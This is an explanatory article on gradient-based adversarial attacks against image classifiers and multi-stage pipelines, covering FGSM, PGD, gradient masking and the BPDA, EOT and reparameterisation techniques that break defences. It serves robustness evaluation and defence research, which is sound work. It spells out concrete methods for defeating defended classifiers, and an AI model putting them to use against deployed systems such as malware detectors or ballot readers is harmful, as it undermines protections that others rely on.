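# Why multi-stage pipelines resist gradient-based adversarial examples

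## Adversarial examples and why attacks follow gradients

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a machine-learning system get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker adjusts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They built an adversarial example from every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the period, labelled every altered copy an ostrich. Researchers have since found the same weakness in malware detectors, robots and systems that read text.

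Attackers usually find an adversarial example by computing the gradient of the system's error with respect to its input, which gives the direction in which small changes to the input raise the error fastest, and then moving the input in that direction. This works well on a single neural network. But many systems in use are pipelines of separate stages, such as a filter, a feature extractor and a classifier, and attacks that defeat the classifier alone often fail on the whole pipeline. Whether such a failure is evidence that the pipeline is safe depends on why the attack failed.

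### Budgets, goals and access

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives a standard definition of an adversarial example. A classifier assigns the label c(x) to an image x, whose true label is c*(x). A second image x′ is an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance of x and c(x′) ≠ c*(x). The largest distance allowed is the perturbation budget, ε.

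Researchers mostly measure distance in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input value. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to about 8 of its 256 brightness levels. The ℓ2 distance is the length of the whole change as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

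The budget is a proxy for "looks the same to a person", so it must be too small to allow a change in the true label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, criticised an earlier paper for reporting 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then identify what was in it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that correct answers within even a sensible budget are necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since real attackers need not stay within it.

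Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are strictly harder to carry out. Athalye and colleagues consider them the more meaningful test on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many similar classes, because confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman proves little. For a defender, robustness to untargeted attacks is harder to establish, because it requires showing that the attacker cannot produce any wrong label.

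Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and any defence around it, but not the random numbers a randomised defence draws at run time. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, note that most authors use "grey-box" for whatever lies between, and that usage is inconsistent even in well-regarded papers. They add a category, the "invisible" system, whose decisions reach outsiders late, mixed with those of other systems, or not at all.

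### Why the direction matters

Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the system's answer for input x moves away from the correct label y. The attacker searches for a change δ, within the budget, that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible.

Random changes to an image rarely make a network misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Optimised changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times as large as the optimised changes, caused errors on 5% of the digits. The optimised changes came from L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses gradients. It minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on a chosen wrong label.

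The gap between random and directed changes is easy to calculate in a linear model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used such a model to argue that adversarial examples don't need an unusual cause. Suppose a system multiplies each of 10,000 input values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get a score. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights. If every input shifts by 0.03, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, each shift adds 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 to the score, and all 10,000 together add 3.

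If the shifts are the same size but have random signs, most of their contributions cancel. The expected change is zero and the typical change is 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03, a hundredth of the directed change. If the system's decision flips when the score rises by 1.5, the directed change is twice the threshold. A random change would have to land 50 standard deviations from its mean to reach it, and the probability of that is below one in 10^500. The advantage grows with the number of inputs n, since the directed change scales with n and the random one with √n. Images have thousands of pixels, so they are easy targets for anyone who has the gradient.

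### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear calculation into an attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker runs the network on x, computes the loss for the correct label, and backpropagates it through the layers to the input. Training also uses backpropagation, but to adjust the weights rather than the pixels. One backward pass gives ∇ₓL, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. The attacker keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves each pixel by the full budget in that direction. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

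On MNIST, with a perturbation budget ε of 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper maxout network to 89.4%. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the deeper network on FGSM examples, its error rate on them fell to 17.9%. Training on random shifts of ±ε instead left it at 86.2%, further evidence that training on undirected noise does little to protect against the attack.

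The linear explanation of adversarial examples has held up less well than FGSM itself. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear inside each one, so the explanation predicts that an image and its FGSM copy lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the regions directly and found that they do not, and that the network is more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The linear example still shows why direction matters so much in high dimensions. But on a real network, the gradient at x describes only the neighbourhood of x, and it may be very different by the end of a full-budget step.

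### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and computing a fresh gradient at each. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the point to the budget. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
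2. Run the system on the current point and backpropagate the loss to get the gradient there.
3. Move every input value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. If a value has strayed more than ε from its original, put it back at the limit. A pixel that began at 100, with a budget of 8, can go no higher than 108 however many steps push it up.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then perhaps restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

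PGD's extra steps make it a stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to withstand PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 brightness levels. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, therefore depends on the attack used, and any measured value is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget withstood FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. Implementations of attacks also differ enough in strength that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a benchmark, AttackBench, for ranking them.

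Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. They also conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods would not find them. This possibility is easy to overlook for an ordinary network, where the evidence for PGD is good, but it becomes important when the gradient itself may be unreliable.

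### Why early research went through the whole model

For most of the 2010s researchers worked on targets that suited these methods. A single neural network is differentiable from end to end, because otherwise nobody could have trained it, so a white-box attacker gets the input gradient almost for free. Rando and colleagues recall that the objective was clear, that automated attacks outperformed people, and that the evaluator had exactly one thing to ensure: that the gradient at the input was smooth and that following it led to adversarial examples. (They judge robustness to small perturbations still largely unsolved, and find gradients much less helpful against language models, whose inputs are discrete words.)

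This habit continued through at least 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, and 63% dealt with computer vision. Researchers knew most about how differentiable image classifiers behave when an attacker has their gradients.

### What happens to the gradient in a pipeline

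Apruzzese and colleagues stress that a deployed model is one component of a larger system, which may filter the input, rescale it or extract features from it before the model runs, and process the model's output afterwards. Some inputs never reach the model. For example, a network intrusion detector can send traffic that matches a known attack signature down a separate route. Conventional self-driving software likewise separates perception, prediction and planning into modules. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) contrast this modular design with newer end-to-end driving systems, in which one trainable model goes from sensor data to steering, and call the newer systems "fully differentiable pipelines". Here, "pipeline" means only a chain in which at least one stage lies outside the final network.

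The simplest case has two stages. A first stage g transforms the input, a classifier f labels the result, and the system computes f(g(x)). Athalye and colleagues use this notation for defences that process an image before classifying it. To attack the system with PGD, one needs the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and the chain rule gives it as a product:

∇ₓL = J_g(x)ᵀ · J_f(g(x))ᵀ · ∇L

∇L on the right is the derivative of the loss with respect to the classifier's output. J_g is the Jacobian of g, a table with a row for each output of the stage and a column for each input. Each entry is the rate at which that row's output changes with that column's input. J_f is the same table for the classifier. The superscript ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, because the calculation runs from the output back to the input. A longer chain has one transposed Jacobian per stage.

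Multiple stages do not by themselves harm the gradient. One of the models that Szegedy and colleagues attacked in 2013 was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input through an internal code. They had trained the autoencoder separately and left it fixed. Both stages were differentiable, so the product of their derivatives existed, and changes averaging 0.086 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. The small network without an autoencoder needed changes averaging 0.058, and one heavily constrained linear classifier needed 0.14.

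The product gives no useful gradient when one of its factors is zero or missing. If J_g is all zeros, the whole product is zero, whatever J_f is. If g is code with no derivative, the product can't be computed. In a strict chain, the input affects the output only through g, so the gradient has no other path. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the input either stays where it started or wanders.

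A system whose gradient is useless to an attacker may still be unsafe. Suppose the linear score with 10,000 inputs is preceded by a stage that rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A tiny change to an input almost never alters its rounded value, so the derivative of this stage is zero everywhere except at the rounding boundaries, where it does not exist. This makes the gradient of the whole system useless, but the same directed shift of 0.03 as before still works. If the input values are spread evenly between the boundaries, about 30% of them cross one, and each of those jumps by 0.1 in the harmful direction. The score moves by roughly 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 3, as much as it did without the rounding. An attacker could find this adversarial example immediately by ignoring the rounding and using the score's own weights, but would find nothing by differentiating the whole system.

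### Three ways a pipeline can resist

"The pipeline resisted the attack" can therefore describe quite different situations, and a bare figure for accuracy under attack does not distinguish them.

The attack may have been oblivious, meaning that the attacker built the examples against f without modelling g. Rounding lets such examples through, but a stage that rearranges or redraws its input may well stop them from working, and the result then applies only to examples made for a different system. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe this as a common way to evaluate defences with a preprocessing stage. The full system can pass such a test and still have many adversarial examples of its own, provided they differ enough from those of the bare classifier. One model in their study lost almost no accuracy on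 examples built against the undefended version, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

An adaptive attack, which takes the whole pipeline into account, may also fail because the gradient is zero, missing or misleading. If adversarial examples still exist, researchers call this gradient masking. It has been a frequent problem. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning venues that better adaptive attacks have bypassed. In response, public leaderboards of robust models excluded approaches that are hard to evaluate, including those with non-differentiable or random components. This made the rankings more reliable but left many pipelines out of the best-controlled comparisons.

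The remaining possibility is that no adversarial example exists within the budget. The system is robust only in this case, and a failed attack cannot establish that. A mathematical proof can, for systems simple enough to allow one. Without a proof, the best evidence is an accuracy figure that holds up when other people attack the system with their own methods. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has such evidence. They measured 45.8% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues, who set out to break nine recent defences, reported 47% for the same approach and could not invalidate the original claims.

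Uesato and colleagues put the distinction into a formula. Let L(θ) be the true adversarial risk of a model with parameters θ, the average loss when every input gets the worst change the budget allows. Let L̂(θ, A) be the average loss under the changes that a particular attack A finds. They define

obscurity(θ, A) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, A)

A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack misses. The true adversarial risk, L(θ), usually can't be computed, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, and so on the gap between it and the risk measured by the original attack. "Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks" reports accuracy gaps for five defences, ranging from nothing measurable, for training on PGD examples, to 75 percentage points, for a denoising network in front of an ImageNet classifier. The paper suggests asking whether an evaluation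 would have detected adversarial examples if there were any. An evaluation that uses an oblivious attack on a pipeline often would not have.

### The argument from failed attacks to robustness

The case for treating a pipeline's resistance as security has four steps.

1. Finding adversarial examples requires a usable gradient of the whole system.
2. A pipeline withholds that gradient.
3. So attackers cannot find adversarial examples for it.
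4. So the pipeline is robust.

Step 1 describes FGSM and PGD accurately, but it is doubtful as a claim about all attacks, since an attacker can also query the system and observe its outputs, or build examples on a surrogate model and hope that they transfer. Step 2 is true of some stages, such as rounding, but false of others, such as the autoencoder above. Even where it is true, the pipeline blocks only the gradient that backpropagation would compute. Attackers can sometimes fill in the missing factor using a differentiable approximation of the stage, a technique known as BPDA, and the resulting gradient may be accurate enough for the attack to work. Step 3 therefore needs "usable gradient" to mean a gradient from any source, but step 2 typically shows only that backpropagation through the original pipeline doesn't provide one.

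Step 4 has a different fault, which is that it does not follow from step 3 even if step 3 is true. Whether an adversarial example exists depends on how the system maps inputs to outputs, but finding one also depends on the attacker's tools, knowledge and patience. As a result, Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful method is enough to show that a defence can be beaten, whereas the defender has to show that no method can succeed.

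A defender might argue that examples nobody can find do no harm, so step 3 is enough for security and step 4 is unnecessary. As precedent, the defender could cite Mądry and colleagues, who compare their own restriction to gradient-based attackers with cryptography, which protects against opponents with limited computing power even though the right key always exists. But cryptographers tie the difficulty of finding a key to specific problems that they have studied for decades, and they assume that the opponent knows the algorithm. The usual evidence for step 3 is a list of attacks that failed.

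## How a stage breaks the gradient and how attackers replace it

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested how well failed attacks show that a defence works. They examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, whose designers all argued that they withstood white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

The design of these seven defences masks their gradients, whereas some networks pick up misleading gradients by accident during training. Athalye and colleagues call this masking by design "obfuscated gradients" and found three causes. Discrete or numerically unstable steps "shatter" the gradient, leaving it missing or wrong. Random steps give a different gradient on every run. Long loops of repeated computation make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Attackers have a remedy for each cause, but each remedy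 should fail under certain conditions.

### Discrete steps

A quantiser is a stage that rounds each input value to the nearest of a few fixed levels. Suppose the levels are 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Every input between 0.375 and 0.625 comes out as 0.50, so the derivative is zero across that range. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) gives bit-depth reduction, a filter that cuts the number of brightness levels in an image, as a practical example of a quantiser.

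An attacker can get round this by running the quantiser normally in the forward direction but treating it as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged, when computing the gradient. The identity has a derivative of 1, so the classifier's gradient passes through unchanged. If the classifier's score rises with this input, the attacker knows to increase it. A step of 0.03 takes the input from 0.60 to 0.63, past the boundary at 0.625, and the quantiser's output jumps from 0.50 to 0.75.

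Smaller steps also work. With steps of 0.003, the output stays at 0.50 for the first eight. An attack using the true derivative would never move the input, but the stand-in has a slope of 1, so the input keeps increasing and crosses the boundary on the ninth step.

An input of 0.60 is a convenient example because it starts close to a boundary. A budget of 0.03 cannot push an input of 0.51 across one. For a whole image, the effect depends on how many inputs are within reach of a boundary. In the previous section's linear score of 10,000 inputs, rounding to the nearest 0.1 did not weaken the directed shift of 0.03, and rounding to levels 0.25 apart does not weaken it either. If the input values are spread evenly between the levels, only 0.03 / 0.25 = 12% of them, or 1,200, cross a boundary, but each of those jumps by 0.25, so the score still moves by 3.

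The spacing of the levels doesn't affect this average as long as it is wider than the shift, because coarser levels mean fewer crossings but proportionally larger jumps. With so many inputs, chance also has little effect, and the total is typically within about 0.08 of 3.

This quantiser helps an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. If the attacker knows the levels, they can leave the 8,800 inputs that would not cross a boundary unchanged and move the other 1,200 only as far as their boundaries. This change has an ℓ2 length of about 0.6 but adds 3 to the score. Without the quantiser, a change of that length could add at most 0.6.

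Treating the quantiser as the identity is the simplest case of BPDA, or backward pass differentiable approximation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced. In general, the system computes f(g(x)), where the stage g has no usable derivative. The attacker chooses a differentiable function ĝ that resembles g, runs the real g forwards, and uses the Jacobian of ĝ on the way back:

∇ₓL ≈ J_ĝ(x)ᵀ · J_f(g(x))ᵀ · ∇L

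Many filters, such as denoisers and compressors, return something close to their input, so ĝ can be the identity. Its Jacobian then drops out of the formula, leaving the classifier's own gradient, computed at the filtered image g(x). This special case is the straight-through estimator, which researchers already used to train networks with discrete parts. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) applies it to the rounding inside JPEG compression to protect people from deepfakes. The goal is to make small changes to their photographs that survive compression and spoil deepfakes from image generators trained on those photographs.

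The stand-in should replace the real stage only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another, presumably because the attacker was then optimising against a system other than the target. Even when BPDA works, the direction of each step is slightly wrong, so it often needs more steps than PGD does on a differentiable system.

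A gradient can also shatter in a system with no discrete steps. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the derivative with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability that the network assigns to that class. If the network is confident enough, p is so close to 1 that the computer stores the difference as zero, and the attacker gets no usable gradient even though the function is smooth. "On Extensions of CLEVER" gives the remedy for one defence of this kind, defensive distillation, which is to attack the logits, the raw class scores before they are converted into probabilities.

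### When the stand-in is unlike the real stage

BPDA should fail when the gradient of ĝ poorly approximates how g responds to small changes. ĝ can match g's outputs well and still have bad gradients, so comparing outputs is not a reliable check.

In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) attacked a real pipeline in which a camera's image processor, the hardware that turns raw sensor readings into a picture, feeds an image classifier. The processor is proprietary and offers no derivative, so they trained a neural network to imitate it. The network's pictures looked like the processor's, but attacks that used its gradients often failed on the hardware. They then attacked the network, ran the altered images through the real processor, and trained the network further on the results. This changed the network's pictures little but made its gradients usable for attacks on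 the hardware. The resulting attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the targeted camera processor and did not affect cameras that used the same classifier with a different processor.

Researchers can rarely compare a stand-in with the true gradient, because a stand-in is usually needed only when there is no true gradient. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) makes this comparison for BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), a defence that applies a random series of image transformations before classification. BaRT's designers had evaluated it with BPDA, using a small neural network to imitate each transformation. Most of the transformations are differentiable, so Sitawarin and colleagues built a version with only those and attacked it in three ways, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with a budget of 16 brightness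 levels. The defence classified 87% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 26% when the attack used exact gradients, 41% when it used the identity as the stand-in for every transformation, and 65% when it used the learned stand-ins, so ignoring the transformations produced a stronger attack than imitating them.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four reasons why the imitation networks worked poorly. First, each network could move information by fewer than 11 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide, so it could not reproduce a crop. Second, its training may have stopped at a poor solution. Third, it had learned from untransformed images, but during an attack it received images that earlier transformations had already changed. Phan and colleagues had to repair a similar fault in their camera model. Fourth, the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of successive stages, so one bad imitation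 can ruin the gradient of the whole series. This matters most for long pipelines, because small errors that an attacker could tolerate in one stage compound over ten.

Defenders can try to exploit this weakness. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposes filters whose output differs so much from their input that the identity is a bad stand-in. In its tests, these filters withstood BPDA, while most older ones, including JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, did not. But this result covers only one stand-in, and an attacker could look for a better one.

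How much the choice can matter is clear from work on spiking neural networks, which save energy by having each neuron output either 1, when its internal potential reaches a threshold, or 0. Every neuron is then a one-step staircase. To train such a network at all, engineers substitute a smooth curve for the missing derivative. One popular choice is

1 / (1 + π²(v − ϑ)²)

where v is the neuron's potential and ϑ its threshold. The curve equals 1 at the threshold and falls away on both sides. Earlier research had found that training works with many different curves. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, asked whether the same is true of attacks. They left the networks' forward pass alone and changed only the curve on the backward pass. On one CIFAR-10 network, with the same attack and the same budget of 0.031, the success rate ranged from 17.4% to 94.6%. On a CIFAR-100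 network with a defence made specially for spiking networks, it ranged from 26.2% to 95.9%.

An evaluator who tried a single curve could therefore have put the robust accuracy of that CIFAR-10 network anywhere between about 5% and 83%. There was no safe default, since a piecewise exponential curve was one of the two weakest choices on that network but the strongest on ImageNet, with a success rate of 100%. A failed BPDA attack is thus weak evidence of robustness until the attacker has tried several stand-ins, and the most successful one gives the figure to report.

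### Random steps

One of the nine defences from 2018 resizes each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The gradient for one combination shows how to fool the classifier at that size and position, but the system will almost certainly draw a different combination next time.

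The remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker stops trying to raise the loss for a particular draw and tries to raise its average over all of them. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, and a sample can estimate it:

∇ₓ E[L(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

At each step, the attacker runs the stage k times with fresh randomness, averages the k gradients, and moves the input in the direction of that average. Athalye and colleagues found that k = 10 gave useful gradients against a defence that randomly switches off neurons.

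The designers of the resizing defence dismissed an attack over many patterns as "computationally impossible". They tested a small fixed set of patterns instead, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8% on images it had originally classified correctly. EOT draws new patterns at each step, so it does not need to go through every one. It reduced the accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the system misclassified it in all ten runs.

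For a stage that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker uses a stand-in inside each of the k runs. This combination has become routine. For example, *PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes a new purification method and tests it against this attack, with the identity as the stand-in and several independent runs per step.

Averaging also helps against some systems with no randomness. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced a network's usual activation function with one that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. A small change in the input alters which values are the largest, and the output jumps. Their stated aim was to invalidate the gradient at densely spaced points, and their networks did better than conventional ones under white-box attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes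 the design as an extreme version of something many defences do by accident, and notes that its success would have contradicted the common view that masking is a fundamental flaw. But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that an attack with 400 PGD steps and an averaged gradient estimate showed that the networks were vulnerable.

EOT should fail when individual gradients vary so much that averaging over any practical number of runs still leaves mostly noise. The error of the average falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. Sitawarin and colleagues quote a standard result for convex problems that, after T steps, the attacker's distance from the optimum is of the order of 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures the spread of the gradients. Neural networks are not convex, so this is only a guide, but it implies that an attack with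 less variable gradients should be much stronger.

They tested the prediction on their own defence, a random series of differentiable transformations tuned for robustness. On the ImageNet subset, it correctly classified 89.0% of unaltered images and 70.8% of images attacked with ordinary EOT. A new attack with three changes reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

- It averaged the classifier's raw scores over the random draws before computing the loss, and used a linear loss: the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one.
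- It gave more weight to the gradient that flows through the network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.
- It used an optimiser with several kinds of momentum, so that each step drew on the direction of many earlier steps.

The new optimiser alone left accuracy at 23%, and the other two changes without momentum left it at 51%. The attack needed over a thousand steps before its results levelled off. The defence and its exact gradients were the same throughout, so the drop from 70.8% to 6.3% came entirely from a better attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 33.8% to 29.9%. The randomness therefore gave some protection there, but less than training on PGD examples, for which Sitawarin and colleagues measured 45% accuracy.

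### Long loops

A stage can be smooth and deterministic and still have no usable gradient. Some stages work by optimisation, adjusting the input over many small steps until it meets some criterion. Backpropagation through such a stage multiplies one Jacobian per step. Over a hundred steps, a change that shrinks to 0.9 of its size at each step ends at about 0.00003 of its original size, while one that grows by a factor of 1.1 at each step ends nearly 14,000 times larger. Recurrent networks have the same difficulty with long sequences.

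BPDA can sometimes jump over the loop, provided that the stage's output is close to its input. Another way is to make the loop irrelevant by a change of variable, which Athalye and colleagues call reparameterisation. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the stage leaves alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

If the attacker only considers inputs of the form x = h(z), then f(g(x)) = f(h(z)). This removes the loop, so the attacker can follow the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z.

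For example, suppose that a stage uses a long iterative search to move any point in the plane to the nearest point on a circle of radius 1. The attacker sets h(z) = (cos z, sin z). Every such point is already on the circle, so the search leaves it unchanged, and the attacker can vary the angle z and ignore the search. The attacker only has to keep h(z) within the perturbation budget around the original input.

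Searching only among points that the stage leaves unchanged fails if none of them is both adversarial and close enough to the original. It also fails if the real stage alters points that it should leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues had this second problem with Defense-GAN, a purifier for handwritten digits. They found adversarial examples that would have beaten a perfect version of it, but its imperfect search altered them, so the researchers fell back on BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. Much of the defence's remaining accuracy came from errors in its search.

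### What happened to the nine defences

Athalye and colleagues used these three techniques to break six of the seven gradient-masking defences completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. The table shows their results for the defences whose before and after figures are easiest to compare, with adversarial training on PGD examples as a contrast.

| Defence | Data and budget | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
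|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, normalised ℓ2 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, and they tested it with an attack built for the discrete code. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the same threshold. The ramp is a crude approximation because, for a pixel at 0.66, it has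 a slope at the six levels already switched on but none at the seventh, which would switch on next if the pixel got brighter. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1% at about half the budget and to 0% at the full budget.

Combining the encoding with adversarial training gave 30% accuracy under the new attack, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against the designers' weaker attack and had not learned to withstand a stronger one, so masking had undermined the training as well as the evaluation.

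The five input transformations were cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, a method that drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. EOT overcame cropping and rescaling, BPDA with the identity function overcame bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and the last two required both techniques. The targeted attack produced the chosen wrong label every time. The designers had credited the transformations' success partly to the attacker not knowing the random choices, but EOT doesn't require that knowledge.

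Only two of the nine defences showed no masking, and both were forms of adversarial training. The weaker one had a claimed accuracy of about 15% at a budget of 0.015, where the approach of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the designers' claims for either defence. They trust the 47% figure for the Mądry network partly because gradient attacks on it do succeed on some images. An attack that works about half the time is evidently following a useful gradient, so its failures on the other images are stronger evidence of robustness than the failures of an attack that almost never works. They add that adversarial training had proved difficult on data as large as ImageNet, and that training on ℓ∞ examples gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

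### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a system is masking its gradients.

- **A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.** The iterative attack should be strictly stronger, so it has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. With thermometer encoding, examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, when the designers' white-box attack had left it at 80%.
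- **An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.** Such an attacker could replace the whole image.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.** They suggest 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget does not lead to more success.** Every change within a small budget is also available within a large one.

In all five cases, the attacker has more information, more steps or a larger allowed perturbation but does no better, so something must be wrong with the attack. These signs are useful because checking them does not require knowing the system's true robustness.

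These tests for gradient masking still catch problems. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied attacks on neural networks that read paper ballots, and let some of the attacks change each pixel by up to 255 brightness levels, the full range. Such an attack should have left one network with no accuracy, but the network kept 16% on one set of ballots under an iterative attack with momentum. The study traced the masking to the cross-entropy loss and turned to refining a stronger version of PGD. Designers of new defences also use the tests to support claims about their own work. For instance, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks that attacks on its defence get stronger with more iterations.

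But a system that shows none of these signs may still be masking its gradients. Athalye and colleagues say that the list may not cover every case. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) tried to measure masking and offers a further test, which is that switching to a stronger attack should not cause a large drop in accuracy if a model is truly robust. It is hard to say how large a drop indicates masking. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost about ten percentage points when the attack changed from FGSM to PGD, yet Athalye and colleagues do not believe that it masks its gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that no single procedure yet works across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

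The standard remedy for gradient masking is to run several different attacks, including one that uses no gradients (*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, 2026). AutoAttack, the most popular package for testing robustness, runs three attacks that use gradients and one that doesn't, Square Attack, which makes random changes to the input and keeps those that raise the loss.

### A smooth stage that masks

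A pipeline can resist gradient attacks even when all its stages are differentiable, deterministic and short. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) showed this in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* by putting a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients to flow. They kept the classifier fixed and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with an extremely small learning rate. The method worked every time, across three datasets and several types of classifier.

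On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had 0% accuracy under PGD without the denoiser. With the denoiser in front, its accuracy was 88% under PGD, close to its 91% on unaltered images, and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Accuracy fell to 1% under Square Attack and to 0% under BPDA, which replaced the denoiser with the identity when computing gradients.

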